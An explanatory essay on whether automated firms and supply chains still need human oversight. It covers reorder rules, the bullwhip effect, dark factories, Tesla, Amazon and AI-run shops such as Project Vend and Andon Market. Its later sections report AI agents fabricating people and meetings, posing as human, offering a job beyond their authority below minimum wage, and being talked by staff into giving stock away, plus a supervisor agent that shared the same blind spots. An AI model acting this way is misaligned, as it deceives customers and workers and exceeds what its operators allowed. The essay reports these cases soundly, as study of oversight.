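# Do Fully Automated Firms and Supply Chains Still Need Human Oversight?

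## What do full automation and human oversight mean?

Full automation of a firm or supply chain means that software makes and carries out all routine operating decisions without human approval. These decisions include how much stock to order, what price to charge and when each employee works. Human oversight means that people supervise the software and have the authority to change what it does. A supply chain is the series of businesses that a product passes through on its way to a customer, and each stage, such as the factory, distributor, wholesaler or retailer, is called an echelon.

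Companies have long used software to place orders, but AI agents are new. An agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as email, browsers and payments. It can do things that older business software could not, such as haggle with a supplier in writing. Since 2025, companies have put agents in charge of a few small real businesses. That year the consulting firm BCG also described an "AI-only firm", a network of specialised agents under an AI chief executive, with no employees, but said that no such firm existed yet.

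### Physical work and decisions

Firms can automate physical work, such as moving pallets, and decisions, such as how many pallets to buy. In *Digital Operations*, Boute and Van Mieghem (2021) make a related distinction between digital technology that replaces manual work and technology that helps people work more cleverly.

A business can automate its physical work and its decisions separately. People may manage a factory that has no workers on its floor. In an AI-run shop, software may choose the stock and the prices while people fill the shelves. The agent in Project Vend, a trial shop run by the AI company Anthropic, was given decision-making tasks. Its instructions, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) summarises them, were to stock items that employees would want, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit. BCG expects a similar division in industries that handle physical goods, with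 agents coordinating the work and people or robots handling the goods.

Headcount is a poor guide to oversight. An engineer may monitor an empty factory all night, while a warehouse with two hundred pickers may have nobody who checks what the software orders.

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, also distinguish "authority", the permission to decide, from "autonomy", independence in deciding. A program may have authority to place every order under $5,000 but little autonomy if a buyer checks each one. In their survey of recent research on agents in supply chains, people typically hand restocking, production scheduling and transport planning to agents, while still defining the constraints and supervising.

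### How software reorders stock

Restocking is a simple example of an automated decision. Suppose a shop sells about 20 cartons of oat milk a day, and its supplier delivers three days after receiving an order. This delay is called the lead time. The software forecasts that the shop will sell 60 cartons during the lead time. Because the forecast could be wrong, it adds a buffer of 15 cartons, called safety stock, which brings the target to 75 cartons.

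Each evening the software applies the order-up-to rule, which engineers also call a base-stock policy. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) gives it in its usual form:

order = target − (stock on hand + stock on order), or zero if the result is negative

With 15 cartons in the shop and 40 on their way, the software orders 20. It must count the cartons already on order, or it would reorder the same missing cartons every evening until the first delivery arrived.

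The 15 cartons of safety stock depend on a choice about how much risk of running out to accept. A common method, used in *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023), assumes that forecast errors follow a normal distribution and sets the buffer so that stock covers demand with a chosen probability. For 95 percent, the buffer is about 1.64 times the standard deviation of the error over the lead time, so a standard deviation of 9 cartons gives a buffer of about 15.

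The 95 percent figure comes from the ratio p/(p + h), which *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses, where p is the profit on a unit sold and h is the cost of holding an unsold unit for one period. A carton that earns $1.90 and costs 10 cents to hold gives 0.95. A computer can easily calculate this, but someone still has to decide what counts as a cost, such as whether to include the permanent loss of customers who find an empty shelf.

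Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025), in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, note that the rule minimises the combined cost of holding stock and making customers wait, provided that changes in order size cost nothing. Once a factory has to pay overtime to meet the peaks, other rules do better. The forecasts also depend on assumptions, often that demand follows a stable pattern and that lead times are known. For this reason, Baek and colleagues write, inventory management today mostly leaves a person to accept, adjust or override the recommended order.

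### The bullwhip effect

In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow as demand information passes up a supply chain. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the standard example of Pampers nappies. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, but executives at Procter & Gamble, which makes Pampers, found modest swings in shop sales, larger ones in distributors' orders, and still larger ones in the company's own orders for materials. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, describe the problem as distorted information, because a supplier that plans from its customers' orders has a misleading picture of sales.

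Researchers measure the effect by dividing the variance of orders by the variance of demand. A ratio above one means that orders vary more than demand. For one British dairy product in the survey by Petropoulos and colleagues, the ratio was 7.68.

The oat milk example shows how this happens without anyone panicking. Suppose sales jump from 20 to 26 cartons for one day, and the software moves its forecast a third of the way toward the new figure, to 22 a day. The target rises from 75 to 81, so the shop orders 32 cartons, 26 to replace what it sold and 6 to reach the new target. A wholesaler with the same rule and lead time receives an order for 32 instead of 20 and, by the same arithmetic, orders 44. The wholesaler's order has risen by 24 cartons because customers bought 6 extra. The next day, sales return to 20 and the shop orders only 18.

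Petropoulos and colleagues report a proof that the order-up-to rule always produces the bullwhip effect when the forecast is a moving average or the kind of smoothed average used here, regardless of the demand pattern or lead time. Better forecasts can avoid the effect in some cases, and the swings in orders grow more slowly from stage to stage when every stage can see actual customer demand. The effect may also not show up in figures that combine all of a company's orders over many months.

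A person who checked the shop's order for 32 cartons would find nothing wrong, because the problem is visible only to a person or program that looks at several firms at once.

### Five jobs that go by the name of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its operation creates risks. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly describe it as monitoring, validating, intervening and overriding. For a firm, it helps to define oversight slightly more broadly and separate it into five jobs.

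1. Setting goals. Somebody chooses the 95 percent, and decides whether the shop should sell oat milk in the first place. Trumpler and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, in which agents take over first the execution of tasks, then the forming of tasks, then the breaking down of goals and finally their interpretation. Ownership of the goal stays with a person at every level.
2. Approving decisions. A buyer reads the proposed order and releases it.
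3. Watching for trouble. This means comparing what the system does with some standard, such as a waste limit or a legal rule.
4. Intervening and repairing. It covers cancelling one bad order as well as retraining or redesigning the program that produced it. Gaube and colleagues stress that it takes both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it.
5. Answering for the result. Someone signs the supply contract and faces the customer, the regulator or the court. No jurisdiction recognised an AI system as a legal person when BCG surveyed the matter in 2025, so software could not sign binding documents or take on a director's duties.

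In a corner shop, the owner does all five jobs. Large firms divide them among different people, and Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers: people who can correct single outputs in real time, people who study patterns over weeks and adjust the system, and people who enforce laws and contracts. A firm divides the jobs badly if it makes an employee answer for the orders but gives them no way to stop one. The same researchers call this an illusion of human control.

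### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in a system's decisions. A human in the loop must approve a decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can stop it or reverse its actions. With the human out of the loop, no one approves or watches the decisions as the system makes them.

A good way to tell the first two apart, from Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process produces no result until she acts, whereas with a human on the loop, it continues unless she intervenes. Here is the evening order for 32 cartons under each arrangement.

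| Arrangement | What happens to the order | If the buyer is ill that day |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The software drafts it; the buyer reads it and presses "send" | No milk arrives |
| On the loop | The software will send it at six o'clock; the buyer sees it on a screen and can cancel | The milk arrives, and so would a mistake |
| Out of the loop | The software sends it and nobody looks | Nothing changes |

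A well-known scale of automation puts veto and approval on adjacent steps. Baum and Laux argue that the two differ in kind, and that the scale does not show this.

Usage is less consistent in borderline cases. Suppose the buyer never sees the daily orders but reads a log of them on Fridays. Baum and Laux count this as a delayed form of being on the loop, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies their usage to a system that people reviewed periodically. Baum and Laux also count limits that a person sets in advance and can later revise, so a guardrail (a fixed limit that software enforces, such as a cap of 100 cartons per order) would qualify. But in the ordinary sense, the buyer is out of the loop for Tuesday's order, because the milk has already been sent when she reads the log and her review can only improve later orders.

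Most firms could sensibly mix the arrangements, requiring approval for a new supplier, allowing a veto over large orders and leaving routine milk orders unreviewed. Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee oversight, because someone who clicks "approve" on everything is not overseeing the process. Baum and Laux hold that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. Designers of AI agents have good reason to worry about this, because agents often prompt users for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

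### The argument for removing oversight

The case for taking people out of the loop has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system decides better than people do, on average.
2. People are slow and they cost money.
3. Software can catch the errors that the system still makes.
4. Therefore human review adds nothing, and a firm should drop it.

Full automation can appeal even to cautious firms. BCG points to firms that have no wage bill and operate at all hours, and to insurers that already rely heavily on AI and report processing claims more than fifty times faster. The legal paper *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that if autonomous tools really surpass human specialists, company directors could probably meet their duties without adding human checks. It calls the erosion of oversight a matter of time, but considers human oversight essential for as long as people are at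 least competitive at some of the tasks, including monitoring.

A reviewer who makes worse decisions than the software on average can still improve its results. Suppose that the software gets 95 orders in 100 right and the buyer, working alone, would get 85 right. If she reviews the software's orders, corrects three of the five bad ones and spoils one good one, the total rises to 97. If she spoils six good ones instead, it falls to 92. The result depends on whether she can tell the bad orders from the good, which her own average does little to show. The size of the errors matters too, because one mistaken order for 30,000 cartons could wipe out the gain from a year of slightly better orders.

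To test whether the system decides better, researchers need to give the same decisions to software alone, to people alone and to both together. Baek and colleagues come close to this. They first ran automated methods through 1,320 test cases, some with shifting demand or lost deliveries, and found that a language model using a standard ordering formula did better than either one by itself. Then 69 participants in a classroom played an ordering game. On a profit scale where higher is better, the model with the formula scored 0.482 without people, 0.534 when participants saw its advice and made the final decision, and 0.464 when the model decided and participants could only give guidance every four periods. The lighter form of involvement therefore did no better than the model without people. People helped most where the model's output was based on a mistake about the situation, such as missing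 a lost order. This is decent evidence that review can add value even when the software is good, but the game had three products and used lightweight models, and much stronger ones have come out since.

Any estimate of what human review costs must include the monetary value of the reviewer's time and of the delay. The classroom study cannot provide this estimate, because its profit figure counts sales and the cost of holding stock but not the participants' hours. The cost will surely differ from task to task. Spending ten minutes a day on a milk order costs little, but if a website changes thousands of prices an hour, a person could not approve each one in time.

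Researchers can find out whether software can catch the remaining errors by planting faults and studying records of real failures. The faults that matter most affect the system and its checks together. If the program that raises alarms reads the same sales data as the program that places orders, one broken data feed disables both. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and a checker that catches many independent errors may still miss it.

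Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would need a separate trial that ran the same system, with the same software checks, both with and without human review. The trial would have to count the good orders that reviewers spoiled as well as the bad ones they caught. It would also have to last long enough, or include enough staged breakdowns, to capture serious system failures, because Gaube and colleagues list taking over when the system fails as one way oversight reduces harm.

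The argument also applies only to approving and watching, and perhaps to some repairs. It gives no reason to think that software should choose a firm's goals or could be held responsible for its debts. BCG thinks the technical obstacles to AI-only firms will probably be overcome, but it still expects human founders to define these firms' missions and sign on their behalf for the foreseeable future.

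## How far have factories and retailers taken people out?

Factories have gone furthest in automating physical work. The best-known case of automating business decisions is the online retailer Amazon, which automated much of its buying with software years before AI agents existed. All of these companies kept some people, whose work is a fair indication of what the machines could not do or what nobody wanted to leave to them.

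### Factories without workers on site

Engineers call production "lights-out" when machines run with nobody on the factory floor, and journalists often call such a plant a dark factory. The classic example is a plant run by FANUC, a Japanese company that uses robots to build robots. Machine Design's *Barely There* gives an estimate that the plant makes 50 robots in 24 hours and can run untended for up to 30 days. The 30-day figure has been around since the early 2000s, and because it is a maximum, it doesn't show how long a typical run lasts. People still handle preventive maintenance, high-level programming and supervision of the robots, according to the trade site Industrial Automation India.

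FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, a short history of the company's sheet-metal factory, is more informative because it also covers the problems. In the first building, which opened in 2000, robots cut, bend, weld and paint metal for cabinets. Parts moved through it inefficiently, and the line had small stoppages. For a second building in 2011, FANUC changed the layout, added storage between machines to cut waiting time, and used robots with built-in cameras. A third, in 2016, had automatic checks of bending angles and welds. When FANUC renewed the first building from 2022, it installed devices that clean the dies, so machines took over some of the maintenance too. After more than two decades of this work, its stated goal for the building was to run for long hours "with minimal staff" rather than with none.

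Chinese dark factories now get most of the attention. In May 2026 a CBS crew visited an air-conditioner plant in Zhuhai that the manufacturer Gree runs around the clock. CBS News' *As Trump visits China, will he seek investment* reports that a factory of its size would typically employ about 10,000 people, while this one needs 1,000, a third of them engineers. That is 90 percent fewer people, but still a large workforce for a "dark" factory. Gree's general manager expects future production lines to need many engineers to design, install, inspect and maintain them.

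In other plants, people have moved to a control room. In *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 武 and 洪 (2026) describe a plant of the steel group Ansteel where robots patrol and sweep around two large grinding mills while staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. They also visited a machine-tool workshop in Shenyang that can run 24 hours a day. Its software raises an alarm when it detects an open flame or someone smoking, which suggests that people still go inside. At the kitchen-appliance maker Robam, workers send production instructions to the factory remotely and track orders on a screen, according to Xinhua's *How AI is reshaping China's manufacturing landscape*.

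Some claims of full automation cover only part of a plant's work, or only what the plant could do in theory. *'Tickets' to visit Chinese factories are hard to get* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, reports 100 percent automation at a Geely car plant "in core processes including stamping, welding and painting". That list does not include final assembly, in which a car gets its seats and wiring. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that a Chang'an car plant with over 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles can "theoretically" operate without human labour. It also warns that Chinese firms have a reason to exaggerate their robot purchases, because the government subsidises those purchases.

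The electronics company Xiaomi makes the boldest claim, that its system for a phone factory in Beijing diagnoses and fixes its own faults, according to New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year*. Yet Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Tech Enabling China's 'Dark Factories'* reports that Xiaomi began retraining assembly workers as robotics technicians in 2024. The most useful figure would be how often a person has to step in, but companies prefer to publicise output and savings.

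Some of these factories have also automated part of their planning. When a customer orders a customised excavator from the machinery maker Zoomlion, the system generates the production order by itself. Software also recommends how to make new products. Setting this up took a team of welding, robotics, vision and algorithm engineers, as a manager explains in People's Daily Online's *Inside China's smart factory, machines think and see*.

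### Tesla puts people back on the line

In 2017 the American carmaker Tesla tried to automate much of the final assembly of its Model 3 sedan as well. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised a highly advanced factory, which he called an "alien dreadnought", and expected to build at least 100,000 of the cars in the second half of that year. By the end of the year Tesla had made fewer than 2,700, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Hell for Elon Musk Is a Midsize Sedan*.

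Tesla's first trouble with automating Model 3 production was that the line for packing thousands of battery cells together did not work, so people packed them by hand for a time. Robots were also bad at bolting down seats and connecting their wiring. Workers took over both tasks, while robots kept moving the seats into place (Morris, 2018, *The Agility, Persistence, and Pain Behind Tesla’s Model 3 Manufacturing Turnaround*, drawing on New York Times reporting).

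The largest system that Tesla tore out carried parts to the assembly line on a network of conveyors with 500 lifting machines. In February 2018 Musk told analysts it was "probably the most sophisticated in the world". Fortune's *‘Words Fail Me. It’s Insanity.’ While Elon Musk Loves Tesla’s New Tent* (2018) reports that it was gone by spring and that teams of people moved the parts instead.

Tesla later blamed the dense layout of the line and the lifters' downtime. Downtime adds up across machines. As a rough example, suppose a line needs 500 machines at once, and each works 99.9 percent of the time and fails independently of the others. All 500 would be working only about 61 percent of the time (0.999 to the power of 500). Storing parts between machines reduces the disruption, because the rest of the line can keep running while someone fixes a fault.

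Musk's favourite example of a silly robot was one that placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. On Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), he said that it often failed to pick up the mat or put it in a random place, so the line kept breaking down. The maintenance engineers needed to keep it running cost far more than paying someone to place the mats by hand. Musk then asked whether the car needed the mats at all. Tesla tested a car with and without them, found no difference in cabin noise, and dropped the part, which a more reliable robot would have kept installing.

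In June 2018 Tesla built another assembly line, partly from scrap, under a large tent outside the factory and staffed it mainly with people. Manufacturing experts ridiculed it. At the end of the month, Tesla reached its goal of 5,000 Model 3s in a week. Tesla (2018) told shareholders in its second-quarter letter that quality and production cost were roughly the same on the tent line as on the automated one. This is the closest the episode comes to a side-by-side test, although it relies on Tesla's own assessment. General assembly accounted for about 3 percent of the car's cost, excluding components, so automating it could not have saved Tesla much money.

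In an April 2018 tweet quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*, Musk called Tesla's excessive automation "my mistake" and added, "Humans are underrated." In July, he told Bloomberg Businessweek that "we were huge idiots".

Tesla's retreat from automation was smaller than people often suggest. In its first-quarter letter, Tesla (2018) admitted to "too much automation too quickly", but it listed cutbacks only in portions of the battery module line, part of the system for moving materials, and two steps of general assembly. It described these cutbacks as temporary. Stamping, body welding and painting stayed highly automated, and some processes needed far fewer workers than on Tesla's older lines. Still, a manufacturing consultant estimated that Tesla used more than three times as many hours of labour per car as Toyota, which needed about 30. Tesla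 responded to complaints about the size of its workforce by saying that it made more of the car itself.

Robots have also improved since 2018. At a television factory in Huizhou, a robot with 3D vision now connects cables to the ports on each set, which people used to do by hand. The manufacturer, TCL, reports that 99.8 percent of the products pass inspection (闫, 2026, *Inside China's factories, computing power is reshaping manufacturing*). A television on a conveyor is probably easier for a robot to work on than a loose wire under a car seat. Even so, Tesla's trouble with wiring is weak evidence about what a robot can do today. Its failure with the mats remains more relevant because it began with a decision about what to build.

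### Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel"

While Tesla used robots to replace manual work, Amazon set out to replace the judgement of its vendor managers, well-paid employees who each looked after a set of brands. A vendor manager for a detergent brand would work out how much detergent each warehouse needed and when, negotiate the price with the manufacturer, and place the orders.

In 2012 Amazon's leaders began to ask whether people needed to forecast demand and order stock. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes what followed. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, found that textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 100 or 1,000 popular products, but Amazon sold 20 million, and the methods failed for products that people bought only occasionally. His team tested each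 new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what Amazon's staff had ordered.

Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon showed them to vendor managers, who used them as advice and still made the decisions. In 2015, under a programme named "Hands off the Wheel", the system took over the ordering, and senior leaders set high targets for the share of actions taken without human involvement. Around 2016, software also took over negotiations for "lightning deals", short sales on the site. Suppliers logged into a portal that determined whether Amazon would take the deal and how many units it would buy.

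At first, managers could easily override the software. If a brand was about to launch a big advertising campaign, for instance, a manager could raise the order to meet demand that the forecast had missed. Amazon increasingly discouraged this, as former and current employees recall in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018). Anyone who overrode the system had to justify it, and some changes needed approval from a much more senior category manager. This reversed the usual form of review, because the software's order went through by default and a human decision could need approval.

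This policy makes sense if most overrides make orders worse, which is plausible when the person is guessing and the software has years of sales data. It makes much less sense for the advertising campaign, where the manager knows something the data doesn't include. A rule that makes every override awkward discourages informed overrides as well as guesses. Much of the evidence that the software bought better than people also comes from former employees, some of whom ran the project. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016 who lost some of her freedom to order, agreed that it was "a better model".

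The vendor managers became "more auditors than doers", according to TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, a second extract from Kantrowitz's book. When an order looked wrong, they had to find out which input had caused the problem. In one example from Herbrich, the system kept missing its forecasts for some basic clothes, including white socks, which should be among the easiest products to predict. A review found that Amazon's data contained 58,000 colour categories because of misspellings and variant names. The forecasts recovered after Amazon standardised the colours.

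Many vendor managers moved to other jobs at Amazon, often developing new products and programmes. One former employee said some product categories had gone from 12 people to three in two years. Amazon kept some people in buying, and its recruitment page *Buying, Planning, and In-Stock Management* still describes teams of data analysts, procurement managers and logistics specialists.

In early March 2019, thousands of Amazon's suppliers failed to receive their usual weekly orders. Many had already bought stock months ahead, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported, and one who asked what had happened got a canned reply. Others received an automated message attributing the missing orders to a technical glitch, and the next day thousands learned that the change was permanent. Digiday's *Seeking more control over brands, Amazon pulls the plug* found that the suppliers who lost their orders generally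 sold $10 million or less a year through Amazon and had no vendor manager assigned to them.

Within a week, Amazon reversed most of the cuts and called them a "temporary pause". It gave suppliers 60 days to join its register of brand owners if they wanted to keep receiving automatic orders, according to Digiday's *Amazon walks back vendor purge as sellers look to reduce dependence*. By May, Amazon was planning a larger, permanent cut, three people familiar with the plan told Bloomberg (*Amazon Is Poised to Unleash a Long-Feared Purge of Small Suppliers*, 2019).

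The pattern of Amazon's cuts and its later plans suggest that people chose this policy, rather than an algorithm acting out of control, although some of the cuts were errors. Senior Amazon staff told one agency much the same. Automation let Amazon stop buying from thousands of companies almost at once, and those companies had nobody to call about it.

### Supply chains in 2025 and 2026

AI agents have since taken on routine work in some large supply chains. Deloitte's *The Agentic Supply Chain* reports that C.H. Robinson, an American company that arranges freight transport, used more than 30 agents to process over three million shipment tasks in 2025 and raised its productivity by 30 percent. It also reports that the retailer Walmart uses autonomous agents in inventory management, supplier negotiation and logistics.

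Deloitte advises companies on such projects, so it has an interest in their success. Its evidence for Walmart is that revenue grew 5 percent while inventory grew only 2.6 percent, but that could have happened for many reasons unrelated to agents. The C.H. Robinson figure is more direct, but a count of tasks does not show which decisions still need a person's approval. Reading a customer's email and committing the company to an expensive shipment could each count as one task.

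*The Messy Reality of Supply Chain Automation* (McDaniel, 2026) summarises dozens of conversations with supply-chain executives at two conferences held by the research firm Gartner. Their companies have used machine learning for at least a decade, mostly to forecast demand. Most of them do not let a forecast trigger further action without a person's approval, a step that Amazon automated around 2015. When asked how much of their work was autonomous, the executives said, in effect, "very little".

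The executives blamed this more on adoption than on technology. Many said they would have to redesign their processes completely, and all of them brought up data quality. The same database field may mean different things in different regions, or nobody may have filled it in correctly. Problems like Amazon's 58,000 colours were apparently not unusual. In a separate Gartner survey, eight in ten executives expected autonomous business to be dominant by 2030, though McDaniel doubts the date.

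### Which jobs people kept

Of the five jobs of oversight, companies have most readily taken people out of approving routine decisions. Amazon did this deliberately, with targets. Companies have also automated part of the watching, as with FANUC's weld checks, and moved some of the rest to control rooms like Ansteel's.

Repair has become a larger share of the work that remains. Many of the engineers at Gree do it, and the auditing at Amazon is a form of it. Much of this work is finding out why a system went wrong. With the socks and the fibreglass mats, the fault lay outside the machine that was failing. People also still set the goals, sometimes badly. Musk chose the production targets and the degree of automation, and Amazon's leaders decided how much ordering to automate.

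No company passed responsibility to a machine. Musk publicly took the blame for Tesla's robots. Amazon was just as responsible for the orders it stopped in 2019, but in practice it handled that responsibility poorly, because a small supplier who wanted an explanation got an automated message.

The people who remain are also each responsible for far more products. Herbrich said a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handles between 10,000 and 100,000, although Amazon said he meant these numbers only as an illustration. Checking 10,000 products at one minute each would take more than four working weeks. An auditor in that position can look only at the orders that a customer, a supplier or other software has already flagged.

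## What happened when AI agents were put in charge of real businesses?

Amazon's software took over one task, buying stock, in a company that people had built. Since 2025, AI agents have run whole businesses, though very small ones. The best-known experiments all involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, think AI-run businesses are coming regardless and would rather run the first ones themselves while monitoring them, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Their agents have lost money more often than made it.

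### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Project Vend began in early 2025, when Anthropic put a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, when to reorder, and what to charge. Anthropic gave it web search, a place to keep notes, and access to the messaging service Slack, where employees could ask for products.

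The "AI-run shop" still relied on people. Andon Labs staff filled the fridge and, without telling the agent, posed as its wholesaler. The agent's email tool could not send real emails, so any foolish order went to people who knew about the experiment.

Claudius was good at finding unusual products. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It also refused requests for harmful goods. But it lost money, and its steepest loss came from cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. After one employee asked for a cube, more or less as a joke, others asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

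Claudius also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, Claudius said it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

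At the end of March, the agent began to write as if it were a person. It cited a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, claimed to have signed a contract at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. The episode ended on 1 April, after the agent recorded an invented meeting at which its behavior was explained as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

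Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. It attributed many of the agent's mistakes to poor tools and loose instructions, and expected better models to help as well.

### Seven machines and a $1 truck

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and had tried six language models. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) puts total sales at a little over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. This is better evidence than a trial with one machine, because it covers several models and more than 500 users. However, the users were not typical customers, since people at most sites tried to trick the agent several times a day.

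One agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1 and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent didn't check whether the happy hour was financially viable until someone asked. It then calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 in revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and cancelled the orders.

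A human reviewer also stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing language-processing algorithms. The agent had drafted the email after a customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked it to source new algorithms.

### Phase two of Project Vend

Meanwhile, Anthropic and Andon Labs had been rebuilding the original shop, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes this second phase. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the older model. The agent got a database of customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and links for collecting payment before it ordered anything. It could now always see what it had paid for each item. A second agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts, hats and other merchandise.

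The agent still had no way to pay suppliers, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase.

One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required the agent to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but these were more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters" because checklists preserve what a business has learned from past mistakes.

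The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from the better models, because the tools and instructions changed over the same period and Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pestering the agent for discounts.

### An AI chief executive

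One change tested whether an AI agent could supervise another. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Cash said that all financial decisions needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50 percent.

Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of items given away halved. But Claudius also sent Cash requests to treat customers leniently. Cash refused more than 100 of them and approved about eight times as many, which implies at least 800 approvals. The number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled, and each of these gives up the whole price, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. A manager who saw only the figures for discounts and giveaways would probably have kept the arrangement. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite having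 Cash as its chief executive.

Cash and Claudius sometimes exchanged messages all night, drifting from sales targets to "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic tightened their instructions. The more serious problem was that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. This is a common-mode failure, in which the flaw that leads one agent to propose a bad deal also leads the other to approve it. A fixed rule against selling below cost might have worked better than a second agent with the same weakness, but Anthropic's account does not compare the two.

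Both agents missed a legal problem when an engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling the difference from the January price, so if onions rose to $0.80 the shop would owe the engineer $60. Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans this kind of contract, and Cash cancelled it. Many human shopkeepers have never heard of that law, but fewer would have made the agent's next mistake. It offered an employee a job as a security guard, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

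The chief executive's appointment also went wrong. Claudius held a vote on what to call the new agent, and an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the company had voted for this name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control and give the post to Cash.

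Anthropic then handed the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tested the set-ups from both phases. They talked the agent into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The free goods included a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. A vending machine in a hospital corridor would face fewer people determined to trick it, but an online shop would probably face many more.

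### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved from fridges to a full shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening (SFist, 2026).

Luna chose the brand, the stock, the prices and the opening hours. It found painters through the review site Yelp, gave them directions by phone, paid them, and left a review. It also interviewed job candidates, without always telling them it was an AI. One candidate apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face, and Luna replied that it had no face, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life, which draws on a Bloomberg report.

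Andon Labs remains the workers' formal employer and guarantees their pay, and its staff sort out the wages when Luna cancels a shift. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports, citing Time, that human managers otherwise intervene only when the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. At least on paper, this puts them "on the loop", supervising the agent without approving each decision.

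The agent, Luna, failed at scheduling almost immediately. SFist reports that it assigned no staff to the shop's opening day, while Moneywise says the unstaffed day was the second. Moneywise adds that Luna arranged for a technician and an Andon Labs employee to be there early one Sunday when the employee was not due to work.

After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 remained. The shop had made about $20,000 in sales, and the AI had cost Andon Labs roughly the same amount, according to the German trade site etailment. Rent over five months comes to $37,500, nearly twice the sales. Sales averaged about $130 a day, while Luna had calculated early on that the shop needed around $500 a day to break even.

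Some of this looks like bad shopkeeping. Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. A reporter from the news site SFGATE who visited in September found no customers. *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, had already acknowledged that curiosity brings people in only once.

But it is hard to know how much of the loss to blame on the agent. A human owner could easily lose money selling candles and books on an expensive street, and the founders told reporters at the start that they did not expect the shop to be lucrative. The AI bill is about $4,000 a month, probably less than a human manager in San Francisco would cost, and is a smaller problem than the shop's low sales.

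#### The dismissal

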